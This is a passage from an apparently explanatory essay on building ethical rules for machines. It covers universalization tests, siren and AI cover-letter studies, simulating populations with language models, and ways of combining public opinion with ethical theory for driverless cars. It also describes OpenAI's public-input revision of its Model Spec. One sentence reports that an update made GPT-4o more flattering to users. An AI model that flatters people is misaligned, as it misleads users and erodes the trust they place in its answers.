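Participants in these experiments were told what would happen if too many people used the hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Tan and colleagues left participants to work this out themselves. They showed 49 people clips from 39 versions of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue. The researchers estimated what would happen if everyone felt free to leave by simulating all eight characters taking the shortest path to the water. The characters could all do this without trouble when there were several ponds, but they got in each other's way when there was one narrow entrance. Both the simulated result and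 the actual harm and benefit of the one character's act helped to explain people's judgements. In one version, people judged leaving the queue wrong even though it raised overall welfare.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) interprets universalization as a check on whether someone is claiming a privilege they could not grant to everyone. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to the design of AI.

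Kwon and colleagues wrote the rules of their game, so they could simulate what would happen if everyone left the queue. Researchers have to estimate from evidence what would happen if all real drivers did the same.

### Comparing places and periods

One way is to compare places where m already differs. Kupas and colleagues report that siren use varies widely between American ambulance services, and that some have cut it to between 20% and 33% of medical responses without discernible harm to patients. Researchers could station observers, as Shaikh and colleagues did in Karachi, in cities with high and low siren use, and plot the share of drivers who yield against the share of trips with sirens.

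Comparing cities can mislead because they differ in other ways. Crews in congested cities may use sirens more, and drivers there may yield less because they have nowhere to go. In Karachi, vehicles were much less likely to give way when five or more were in front of the ambulance. Researchers would do better to follow one city before and after its ambulance service changes its siren policy, with a similar city for comparison. Neither method can estimate f(1) directly unless some city uses sirens on nearly every trip. Otherwise researchers have to extend the curve beyond their data, and they could miss a point at which drivers quite suddenly stop yielding.

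The best evidence of this kind about an AI system comes from job applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs, gave some of its members a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared members with and without access, before and after the launch. Access made letters more tailored to the job and raised the chance of a reply from the employer by 5.2%, though the increase in replies did not hold up in every check.

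That comparison corresponds to the small trial. The researchers also looked at the whole market, where the tool soon wrote 16.8% of all letters. The correlation between how well a worker tailored a letter and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which and relied more on workers' reputations instead. Workers who had never used the tool therefore lost some of the benefit of writing a careful letter, which is an example of interference in a real market.

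The whole-market result is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and workers could use that too. The true share of AI-written letters was probably above 16.8%, and it was rising during the study. The result still illustrates how much the generalization test depends on the reason in the action plan. "Use the tool because it makes my letter stand out" is likely to fail, since letters stop standing out when everyone's are good, while "Use the tool because it saves me an hour of writing" passes easily.

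### Trials on whole groups

Researchers can avoid the problem of differences between cities by randomly choosing which cities follow the rule. Everyone in a city then lives with the same policy, so the trial includes the reactions of drivers who hear sirens all day. If researchers also vary the share of ambulances that follow the rule, such as none in some cities, half in others and all in the rest, they can estimate f(m) directly.

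In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 235 local labour markets in France to offer job-search assistance to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible young jobseekers. Those who got help were more likely to find stable work, but partly because they took jobs that would otherwise have gone to jobseekers without help. An ordinary trial within one town would have used these displaced jobseekers as the comparison group and overstated the benefit.

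Such trials are expensive, because each city counts as one observation however many drivers it contains. Suppose 20 cities take part, 10 under each policy, and the share of drivers who yield normally varies between cities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference is then:

2 × 10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 9 points

That is enough to detect a collapse from 90% to 20%, but it could easily miss a fall of 5 points.

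Given the crash figures, it would also be hard to justify telling a whole city's ambulances to run their sirens constantly to see whether drivers stop yielding. A trial that reduced siren use would be more defensible because it wouldn't require endangering patients. Researchers could randomly choose some of the services that now use sirens heavily and have them cut back, as some services have already done by choice. If drivers in those cities began to yield more readily, that would be good evidence that heavy siren use makes drivers less willing to yield.

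### Equilibrium models

When researchers cannot observe f(1), they can try to calculate it. They write down what each group wants and knows, estimate the unknown quantities from today's data, change the rule, and calculate the new equilibrium, which is a state in which nobody could do better by changing their behaviour, given what everyone else is doing. The game of chicken between pedestrians and self-driving cars is a small model of this kind.

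A simple one for sirens assumes that drivers know q, the share of siren trips that are real emergencies, and that each driver yields if q is above a personal threshold. One driver in ten never yields, and the thresholds of the others lie evenly between 0 and 1. Then:

share who yield = 0.9 × q

If ambulances use sirens only for the 20 emergencies in every 100 trips, q is 1 and 90% yield. If they use sirens on all 100 trips, q is 0.2 and 18% yield, close to the 20% in the first example. With s siren trips in every 100, of which 20 are emergencies, the total time saved is:

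s × 3 × 0.9 × (20 / s) = 54 minutes

The s cancels, so extra sirens save no time in total and only transfer minutes from emergency patients to routine ones. The straight line in the first example gave a total of 99 minutes when half the ambulances followed the rule, whereas this model gives 54. Both begin at the same point and end at nearly the same one, so a designer who wants to know how many routine sirens a city can tolerate would need more than the two extremes to choose between them.

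The model's result depends mainly on the assumption that drivers care only about the chance of a real emergency. In reality, many yield out of habit or because the law requires it, and they might go on yielding for years. A survey or simulator study could help show which kind of driver is more common.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses a much more detailed model, based on data about coding jobs from Freelancer.com. Before language models, able workers put more effort into tailoring their letters because they found it easier, and employers learned to treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability. Improving a letter by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. The paper uses data from that period to estimate how able the workers were, how hard they found it to tailor letters and how much employers valued ability. It then calculates the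 equilibrium in a market where letters carry no information.

In the new equilibrium, employers hire workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is partly because more able workers tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when applicants can compete only on price. Wages fall by 5%, which makes up for the less able workers and leaves employers about as well off as before.

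A comparison between members with and without the tool could not have produced these figures, since employers saw both groups' letters in the same market. The model also separates the loss of the signal from everything else that language models changed, such as how fast people can write code. But the answer depends on the model's assumptions. It assumes that employers can judge workers only by their price and public record, and cannot invent a new check, such as a short paid test. If real employers introduced such a check, able workers would lose less.

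Cui and colleagues found no sign that total hiring or wages changed after the tool arrived. This does not necessarily contradict the model, because they observed only the first five months of a partial change and call the result preliminary, while Galdin and Silbert calculated the end point of a complete change. The two studies agree that employers paid less attention to tailored letters. A model that matches the partial change seen so far deserves more trust about the complete one, so designers should look for this kind of agreement before relying on a calculated f(1).

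### Simulated populations

A researcher can simulate drivers with a language model instead of equations. The researcher describes a person, tells the model that local ambulances now use their sirens on every trip, and asks what this person would do. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions simulates a population at little cost and without putting anyone at risk.

These simulations can now predict many survey answers well. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, they gave the interviews and survey responses to Claude Opus 5.5, which correctly predicted 72.8% of each person's answers to other questions in a standard social survey. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own answers 79.5%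 of the time. Given only demographic facts such as age and income, the model predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, hardly better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%).

In economic games that participants played for real money, simulations informed by interviews and surveys predicted behaviour no better than those based on demographics. The simulations stayed closer than real people did to the choice that earns the most. This is a serious weakness for the siren question, because a driver who lets an ambulance pass gives up time for a stranger. A simulation that makes people too calculating would probably underestimate how often drivers yield.

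*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for "digital twins", simulations of particular people built from their answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. The twins were 74.8% accurate by the study's own measure, but the same language model scored 73.4% with no personal information, and random answers scored 62.9%.

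The two studies conflict less than it seems. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which shows whether a twin reproduces how its person differs from others. A simulation can score well across many questions just by predicting what most people think.

A designer who asks how many drivers would yield needs an accurate average more than accurate predictions of individual drivers. The twins were mediocre at this. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten real people.

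An accurate average under present conditions is not enough, because the generalization test depends on how behaviour changes. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested both how well simulations predict people's answers and how well they predict changes in those answers. They simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on messages about climate change. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those of ordinary statistical models fitted to the data. But the simulations' estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the statistical models.

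The simulations had larger errors for what people did than for what they believed. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11, compared with at least 0.39 in the simulations. The language models overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Researchers try to avoid the same mistake when they observe drivers instead of only asking them.

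Li and Ji used small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so the size of these errors may be out of date, but the problem persists with better models. Park and colleagues found that detailed interviews and surveys closed only about half of the gap between simulated and real effects in five published experiments. Most evidence in favour of simulation, according to *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), comes from online experiments in which people read a text and report an attitude, which is a different kind of treatment from hearing a siren on the way to work.

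Simulated people can also interact, which a study of interference requires. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a population of language-model agents reproduced a human group's overall level of cooperation but not the variety of rules that individuals followed. This may be good enough for describing that group, but it is a poor basis for estimating f(1). People's rules determine what they do when conditions change, so two populations that cooperate equally today can react quite differently to constant sirens.

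*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that a group result may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the wording of the prompt. Researchers can check for this by varying those choices, but that will not reveal a fault shared by every version of the simulation. For instance, *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) argues that agents simulated independently do not produce a realistic spread of answers.

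The hardest problem is that nobody can check a simulated reaction to something that has never happened. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which describes a system for simulating societies over time, states that none of its real-world data fully capture the hypothetical scenarios it is meant for. Researchers could partly check simulations against past changes that came as a surprise. For example, they could take a language model trained only on text from before April 2023, describe the cover-letter tool to simulated employers, and see whether they discount tailored letters by anything like 52%. A few such successes would give some reason to trust a forecast about sirens. Until then, simulation is more useful for suggesting reactions that the designer had not thought of, which researchers can look for in real drivers.

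### When every copy already acts alike

For John on the lake, "what if everyone did that?" is a hypothetical question, since he controls only one boat. The designer of a widely used machine, however, decides how every copy behaves. If the same software ran all 20 boats, letting it use the new hook would kill the fish. That harm would be an actual consequence of the designer's choice, so the utility test would count it without universalization.

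Copies of a language model are already in this position. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached users of the same service within days. Before a release, a company typically tries the new version on a small share of users, which is a small trial in the sense described above. Such a trial can show whether people like a chatbot's cover letters while few employers have seen any, but not how useful the letters will be when a large share of applicants send similar ones.

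The generalization test covers everyone who has the same reasons, including rival companies with their own models, so it goes beyond all copies of one model acting alike. A company with 30% of the market that adopts a rule moves m to 0.3 if no competitor follows, and higher if competitors copy the rule because it works. Copies of the same model also behave differently when their users give them different instructions.

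Unlike John, a designer who controls many copies can raise m in steps. An ambulance service could introduce automated siren decisions in one district at a time, measure the share of drivers who yield, and stop if it falls below a level fixed in advance. This works only if people react before the next step. Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters within a month. Drivers hear sirens far less often than employers read applications, and they seldom learn what a siren was for, so their habits could take much longer to change.

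## Combining the evidence with ethical theory

A designer can survey people, observe them and estimate what would happen if every machine acted the same way, but must still decide what the findings should be allowed to change. Researchers have given at least five answers, which can lead to different rules for the same machine. The answers can be compared using one finding, that most visitors to the Moral Machine website wanted driverless cars to spare the young over the old. A German commission had said the year before those results appeared that cars must ignore age.

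### Germany's rule against distinctions by age

Germany's transport minister set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Its 14 members included lawyers, academics, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop. In 2017 the commission published 20 rules. The ninth prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" when an accident is unavoidable. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted a plan that August to implement the rules.

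The commission relied partly on a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court about a law allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. The commission thought cars were different in one respect, because programmers write the software before anyone knows whom a car will hit. A program that minimises the number of victims could therefore be justifiable if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people.

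It did not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members also disagreed about cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many the car can save.

The commission applied the condition of equal risk to the number of victims, but the same condition shows which facts would matter for age. Suppose there are a million young people with 60 years left to live and a million old people with 10. These invented figures show yearly road deaths in each group:

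| | Deaths among the young | Deaths among the old | Years of life saved, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 | – |
| Driverless cars that ignore age | 5 | 5 | 350 |
| Driverless cars that favour the young | 4 | 6 | 400 |

Both kinds of driverless car make everyone safer, but cars that favour the young cut young people's risk by 60% and old people's by only 40%, so they fail the commission's condition. The objection that everyone is treated equally over a lifetime, because every old person was once young, holds only for people born after the cars arrive. Today's 75-year-olds would bear the higher risk without ever having had the lower one.

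### Evidence that only settles test propositions

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson derive test propositions from ethical principles and use evidence only to determine whether those propositions are true. The fact that most people want cars to spare the young is therefore no reason to program them that way.

Their tests might still permit it. Suppose the action plan is to steer the risk towards the older person whenever a crash threatens both an older person and a younger one, because the younger person has more years to lose. That reason would still hold if every car did the same, so the plan passes the generalization test.

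The result of the autonomy test depends on how certain the harm is. If the car is bound to kill one of the two, either choice conflicts with the victim's plans, and neither is ethical under the tests. More often, a car only shifts a small risk from one person to another, and the designer can rationally believe that neither will come to harm. Kim and colleagues use the same reasoning to permit a driver to brake in front of a following car. Both choices then pass, so the utility test decides between them. If the designer measures utility in years of life, the young come out ahead in the table, 400 to 350.

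The scheme could therefore permit what the German rule forbids, for reasons unrelated to public opinion. The designer would need accident statistics, life expectancies and evidence about how people would react, such as whether old people would stop going out on foot.

The weak point of Kim and colleagues' approach is that no finding can count against the principles themselves. If nearly everyone thought hard about the result and still found it appalling, the method would have no step for taking that into account.

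### The ethical opt-out

In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan give public opinion a practical role. Even if ethicists agreed on the best rule for a machine, the rule would do no good if people refused to use machines that followed it. The paper calls this refusal the ethical opt-out. People can opt out of driverless cars by not buying them, out of organ donation by not registering, and out of sentencing algorithms by electing judges who promise not to use them.

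The designer starts with the rule that ethicists favour and estimates how many people would reject it. Roughly:

benefit achieved = benefit if everyone used the machine × share who would use it

Suppose one rule for self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used the cars, but only 40% of people would, so it would prevent 400. Another rule would prevent 800 at full use, but 70% of people would accept it, so it would prevent 560. The designer can adopt the second rule or try to persuade people to accept the first. Bonnefon and colleagues don't favour either course, but they point out that both require knowing what people find acceptable.

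Their best example is the car that might sacrifice its own passengers. The philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, recount the results of the 2016 survey. On a scale up to 100, people rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice them. The philosophers reply that governments can offer people incentives to use the more ethical car, or even compel them. But the survey's participants also said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to minimise deaths.

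The argument is much weaker for age. Buyers have a reason to avoid a car that might kill them, but a rule about which pedestrian to spare does not affect their own risk. The Moral Machine did not ask visitors whether they would refuse a car that ignored age. Old people buy cars and vote, so a rule against them could also provoke refusals. Unless researchers find that people reject cars for ignoring age, the opt-out gives Germany no reason to change its rule.

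People can also reject only what they notice. Bonnefon and colleagues explain that a car's ethical choices mostly appear as small changes in risk, which show up in statistics covering thousands of cars. For example, one car model might kill two pedestrians for every passenger it kills, while another might kill seven. Sentencing algorithms are harder to explain. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score cannot be equally predictive for both and also have the same error rates for both. Someone who rejects such an algorithm as unfair may not know that fixing one kind of unfairness creates the other.

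The main weakness of this approach is that it gives influence to people who can refuse. Customers can decline to buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers, but pedestrians cannot avoid sharing the street with cars that protect their passengers. A company that considered only refusals would tend to protect its customers in ways that endanger other people.

### Testing public judgements against several theories

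Savulescu and his co-authors want public opinion to influence what counts as the right policy as well as what is achievable. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in 1951, in which a person adjusts their moral principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In their collective version, the judgements come from the public, and policymakers compare them with established theories without trying to revise the theories.

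The process begins with surveys, focus groups or citizens' juries. Researchers then discard judgements that depend on the order of the questions, irrelevant wording or a passing mood, and check that participants represent the population, understood the issue and had time to think.

Savulescu and colleagues also give more weight to what people do than to what they say. They cite a survey in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. Part of this gap may arise because women who seek a definite diagnosis are more likely to act on it. The general rule is also a problem because someone who believes in equality but discriminates in practice may regard the belief as their real view and the behaviour as a failing.

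Next, policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public compare the surviving judgements with ethical theories and professional guidelines. The more theories and guidelines support a judgement, the more weight it gets. The group then recommends a policy, which goes through the usual democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this by testing several preferences against three theories. Utilitarians aim to maximise total well-being. Rawlsian contractualists ask what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading some people's rights for other people's benefit. Savulescu and colleagues find this Kantian view in the German report.

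All three theories reject a preference for saving women over men, so policymakers should ignore that preference even if it is popular. Utilitarians, contractualists and the public all support saving the larger number. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin between saving one person and saving five, as the philosopher John Taurek proposed, but in a survey about intensive care for newborns, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five.

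Utilitarians would usually have a car spare the young, who have more life ahead of them, and contractualists plausibly would too, but the German commission forbids favouring them. In the newborn survey, participants favoured an infant who would live much longer than another, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years versus 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise, in which a car might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but treat a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old equally. They leave the final answer to further deliberation and research.

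The survey is weak support for that compromise because the infants differed only in how long they would live. An 80-year-old also differs from a child in having already had a long life, and the survey could not show how much that matters to people.

They also use the Moral Machine less strictly than their own method requires. They accept its results as robust partly because the sample was huge and because people gave the same answers to pictures as to written descriptions. But Bigman and Gray's survey suggests that the preference for the young depends on whether the researcher offers equal treatment as an option. Further research has to settle that dispute before the preference can pass the screening.

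Ethical theories may disagree even about a well-screened preference. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no "ready recipe" for popular judgements that some theories support and others reject, such as those about age.

### Public opinion as a tie-breaker

*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the public a narrower role. Experts choose which features of a situation may matter, and the public supplies the verdicts. Policymakers can use the public's verdicts to break the tie when experts cannot reach a consensus. Two of the researchers also built GenEth, the program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts.

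To demonstrate the method, they took 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, with about 15,500 responses from some 1,200 people. The dilemmas varied the number of pedestrians, their gender and whether they were crossing legally. A program scored both options on each feature. For lawfulness, an option gains one point for each law-abiding person it spares and loses one for each law-breaker. If a car can spare either two people crossing legally or one crossing illegally, the scores are 2 and −1, a difference of 3.

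The program treated the majority's choice in each dilemma as correct and searched for the differences in score that separated chosen options from rejected ones. It produced a rule that a car can follow, which Awad and colleagues summarise as sparing people who cross legally over those who cross illegally. The majority spared the people crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas, including one where saving a boy who was crossing legally meant killing two girls who were not.

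A single condition about lawfulness would fit all these verdicts, but the program's rule also contains conditions about the numbers of women, men and children spared, which the votes did not require. In a new situation, such as one with three possible paths, these extra conditions could change what the car does although nobody voted for them. Someone has to read the learned rule and remove them before it is used in a car. Using the majority's choice also hides how divided people were, since a majority of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

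None of the 16 dilemmas set the young against the old. Awad and colleagues consider the German commission's ban on distinctions based on personal features, such as age, hard to dispute. They think the public could help with questions the commission left unclear, such as how to weigh passengers against pedestrians. On this view, most people's preference for sparing the young would be excluded before any votes were counted.

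That verdict depends on which experts take part. Only a year later, Savulescu and colleagues defended counting large differences in age. If they had been on the panel, the experts would not have reached consensus, and under the tie-breaking rule age could have gone to a public vote. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that experts' choice of features can be biased and can strongly influence the outcome. They suggest letting citizens help choose the features, with experts screening the list, but leave the details to future work.

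### What the affected people would agree to

Another approach is to ask what everyone affected would accept in a fair negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes this as the standard for AI systems. Real negotiations take a lot of time and resources, so the paper suggests substitutes that take less. A machine could simulate the negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone followed a rule, or apply a rule that people have already agreed on.

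One way to measure how good an agreement is, due to the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply the benefits:

mutual benefit = Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Each Δu is what one person gains compared with having no agreement. The machine chooses the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the effort of using it. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours are coming to a New Year's Eve party and have agreed to the noise. Applying the rule takes little effort and usually works well, but a machine that checked what the neighbours wanted would allow an exception.

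The paper tested this on four language models with 240 cases that AI agents might face, half of them easy and half hard. In the hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Those told to pick a method according to the stakes came in between.

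The researchers defined the right answer to the hard cases as the one a negotiation would produce. So the experiment shows that the models can follow this kind of reasoning, but not that the reasoning is morally correct.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked whether people prefer multiplying benefits to adding them. In one scenario, three groups of equal size would save money on medical visits. One proposal saves two groups $101 each and the third $1, which gives the higher sum (203 against 153). Another saves each group $51, which gives the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). When the two methods favoured different proposals and people saw no charts, they chose the higher product in 116 of 216 responses and the higher sum in 37. With charts, they chose the higher product in up to 165 of 216. All the participants were American, and the sizes of the benefits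 were stated exactly, which is rare in real disputes.

This choice of formula matters for the age question. In the table of invented road deaths, cars that ignore age save five lives in each group, so the product is 25. Cars that favour the young save six young people and four older people, so the product is 24. Counting years of life instead of lives multiplies both products by 600, to 15,000 and 14,400, so cars that ignore age still score higher. If the years are added instead, cars that favour the young score higher, with 400 against 350.

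Contractualists who use Rawls's veil of ignorance could reach the opposite conclusion. People who did not know whether they were young or old would expect to gain more years of life from cars that favour the young. So two contractualists could draw different conclusions from the same data because only one assumes that the people bargaining know their age.

The products above compare driverless cars with human drivers, and a different starting point could change the conclusion. If a city already had driverless cars that ignored age, switching to cars that favoured the young would leave old people worse off, and they would have no reason to agree to it.

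The machine's designer has to settle these matters and estimate what everyone stands to gain. A car about to crash has no time to negotiate, so it would need a rule agreed in advance. Because lives are at stake, it would be worth paying for real discussions with both young and old people before writing that rule. A survey showing that most people want to spare the young would not be enough, because the minority who reject such a rule might be the old.

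### Why the verdicts differ

| Approach | What the evidence may change | Verdict on sparing the young | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test propositions (Kim and colleagues) | Which test propositions are true | May be permissible when the car only shifts small risks | Fewer years of life saved than expected |
| Ethical opt-out (Bonnefon and colleagues) | Which rules people will put up with | No reason yet to drop the ban | Buyers refusing cars that ignore age |
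| Collective reflective equilibrium (Savulescu and colleagues) | Which policy has the most support from judgements and theories together | Perhaps, when the age gap is large | A preference that disappears under new wording |
| Tie-breaking (Awad and colleagues) | Which option to choose when experts disagree | No, while experts support the ban | Experts disagreeing about age |
| Agreement (*Resource Rational Contractualism*) | What each person would gain and accept | No, if people bargain knowing their age and multiply their gains | A veil of ignorance, or different risks |

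The Moral Machine finding has little direct effect on most of these verdicts. It could help persuade Savulescu and colleagues if it passes screening, and it might decide the matter for Awad and colleagues if experts disagreed. The other approaches need different facts, such as how many years of life a rule saves or what old people would accept. A designer should therefore choose an approach before collecting data, because even a large opinion survey could fail to provide the facts that approach needs.

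### Letting facts in as norms

Critics can object that giving weight to public judgements indirectly derives an "ought" from an "is". Savulescu and colleagues warn against this mistake themselves. They argue that widely shared moral intuitions are some evidence about what is right, though later findings can overturn them. They add that ethical theories already rest on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers. It is hard to see why only philosophers' intuitions should count.

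This is a good reply to someone who accepts some intuitions as evidence. It states a normative premise openly, so critics can dispute it. But popularity cannot make the premise true. Savulescu and colleagues observe that people almost everywhere once accepted the subordination of women. They also concede that if moral intuitions proved generally unreliable, their method could make a policy politically legitimate but could not show that it was morally justified.

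The opt-out argument needs an ethical premise, such as that a designer should prevent as many deaths as possible. With that premise stated, using data on refusals is not a fallacy, but it would be a fallacy to conclude from low sales alone that a rule was unethical.

For contractualists, the risk lies in how the formula is chosen. Moore and colleagues found that Americans think multiplying benefits produces better compromises than adding them, but that does not make multiplying the right way to settle disputes. A designer who adopted it for that reason would be using a survey to set the moral standard. *Resource Rational Contractualism* argues separately that fair agreement prevents one group from imposing its views on everyone else, and this argument would hold even if surveys favoured adding.

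### Choosing and counting theories

If a judgement gains support from each theory that agrees with it, whoever chooses the theories can influence the result. On age, for example, utilitarians and contractualists disagree with Kantians, which makes the count two to one. Adding a strict egalitarian theory would make it two to two.

The two theories in the majority may not be independent. Savulescu and colleagues find it encouraging that, in an experiment they cite, people choosing behind a veil of ignorance often made the same choices as utilitarians. But if the two theories agree because both involve maximising people's expected benefit, counting them separately counts the same reason twice.

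They answer the worry about selection by saying that policymakers should use theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, while keeping some balance with the principles the public holds. This rules out arbitrary choices, but policymakers must still decide how finely to divide the theories. The simplest remedy is to report the verdict under each theory without adding them up, so that readers can see which theory the conclusion depends on.

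### Screening and the lessons of medical ethics

Screening also leaves room for bias, because analysts could dismiss any result they dislike as prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues answer that researchers can detect many errors without taking a side. For example, if people give different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be unreliable. Researchers may also use moral claims that nobody disputes, such as the claim that skin colour is irrelevant to whose life a car should save.

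This works for uncontroversial cases but not for contested ones such as disability. Some people believe that disability is a real disadvantage, while others consider it a mere difference and would screen out a preference for saving non-disabled people as prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues describe both views without settling which is right. The same could happen with age. An analyst who thinks it ageist to favour the young would discard that preference before comparing it with any theory, whereas another would keep it and find that two theories support it.

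Medical researchers, who have faced these problems for longer, often combine interviews or surveys with ethical argument, an approach known as empirical bioethics. In 2018 a group of European researchers led by Jonathan Ives published standards for such work. Under these standards, researchers should state how they chose their theoretical position, explain and justify their method of combining it with the data, and report how they carried out that method.

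These standards do not determine which theory is right, but they make manipulation easier to spot. In a study of driverless cars, researchers could publish their screening rules before seeing the answers, and report the results with and without the judgements they discarded. Readers could then see if the preference for the young holds only under one analyst's definition of prejudice.

Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, apply similar ideas to rationing health care. They ask whether hospitals should consider patients' responsibility for their own illnesses, and compare collective reflective equilibrium with a referendum, which gives a coarse answer. They argue that researchers should find out under what conditions people hold a view and why, remove biased judgements, and make room for disagreement in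 the policy.

For driverless cars, this would mean asking how large an age gap must be to matter, and whether people care about years left to live, years already lived or the vulnerability of children. Each reason supports a different rule. Someone who cares about vulnerability might favour a child over a 30-year-old but have no preference between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old.

Tsiakiri and colleagues conclude that their procedure can have stronger political legitimacy than a referendum. A supporter of referendums could reply that voters at least make the decision themselves, whereas in collective reflective equilibrium a small group of policymakers interprets what the public meant. Publishing the discarded judgements would partly answer this objection, since voters could then challenge the policymakers' interpretation.

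### When the theories still disagree

Even with perfect data and honest screening, utilitarians and Kantians may disagree about age. Some philosophers treat this as a problem of moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to handle it like uncertainty about facts. The designer gives each theory a probability and calculates:

expected value of a policy = Σ (probability of theory T × value of the policy according to T)

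Suppose the designer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the theories that favour the young and 0.4 to the Kantian view. If sparing the young scores +1 under the former and −1 under the latter, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the designer would program the car to do it. But a Kantian may regard discrimination by age as a grave wrong that should score −10. The expected value is then 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, and the car should ignore age. There is no agreed way to compare the two scales, so the designer can get either answer by choosing how to scale the scores. An unlikely theory can also determine the result if its values are extreme enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

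Savulescu and colleagues prefer the policy that fits the most ethical theories. This avoids comparing the theories' scales, but it ignores how much is at stake according to each theory, and the result still depends on how the theories are counted.

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord suggest imagining a parliament in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Kantian delegates might accept software that reduces the number of injuries in exchange for a ban on distinctions by age and gender. The German commission's ninth rule resembles this bargain, since it prohibits those distinctions but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". This doesn't prove the rule right, because the result depends on the probabilities and on what the delegates care about most. But it could give a utilitarian who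 is unsure of utilitarianism a reason to keep the ban.

### A documented change to a machine's rules

In 2025, OpenAI used public judgements to revise the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. When it compared participants' rankings of chatbot answers with the existing rules, the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

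The researchers tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the text and kept those that made a model applying it agree with participants more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, inferring from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But no researcher could read the responses of a much larger group this carefully.

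OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the rules already intended, from changes of principle. It was less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the document.

The automated method aims for agreement with the participants, which is the wide use of human data that Kim and colleagues reject. OpenAI's internal review of the proposals restrained the method, much as experts do in the scheme of Awad and colleagues. The reviewers considered safety policy and the risk of mass manipulation, but also practical matters, such as product changes already under way and whether a model could reliably work out a user's intent. A company can sensibly consider all of these, but only some are ethical reasons. The standards from medical ethics would also require OpenAI to state which ethical principles it used and how it weighed them against convenience.
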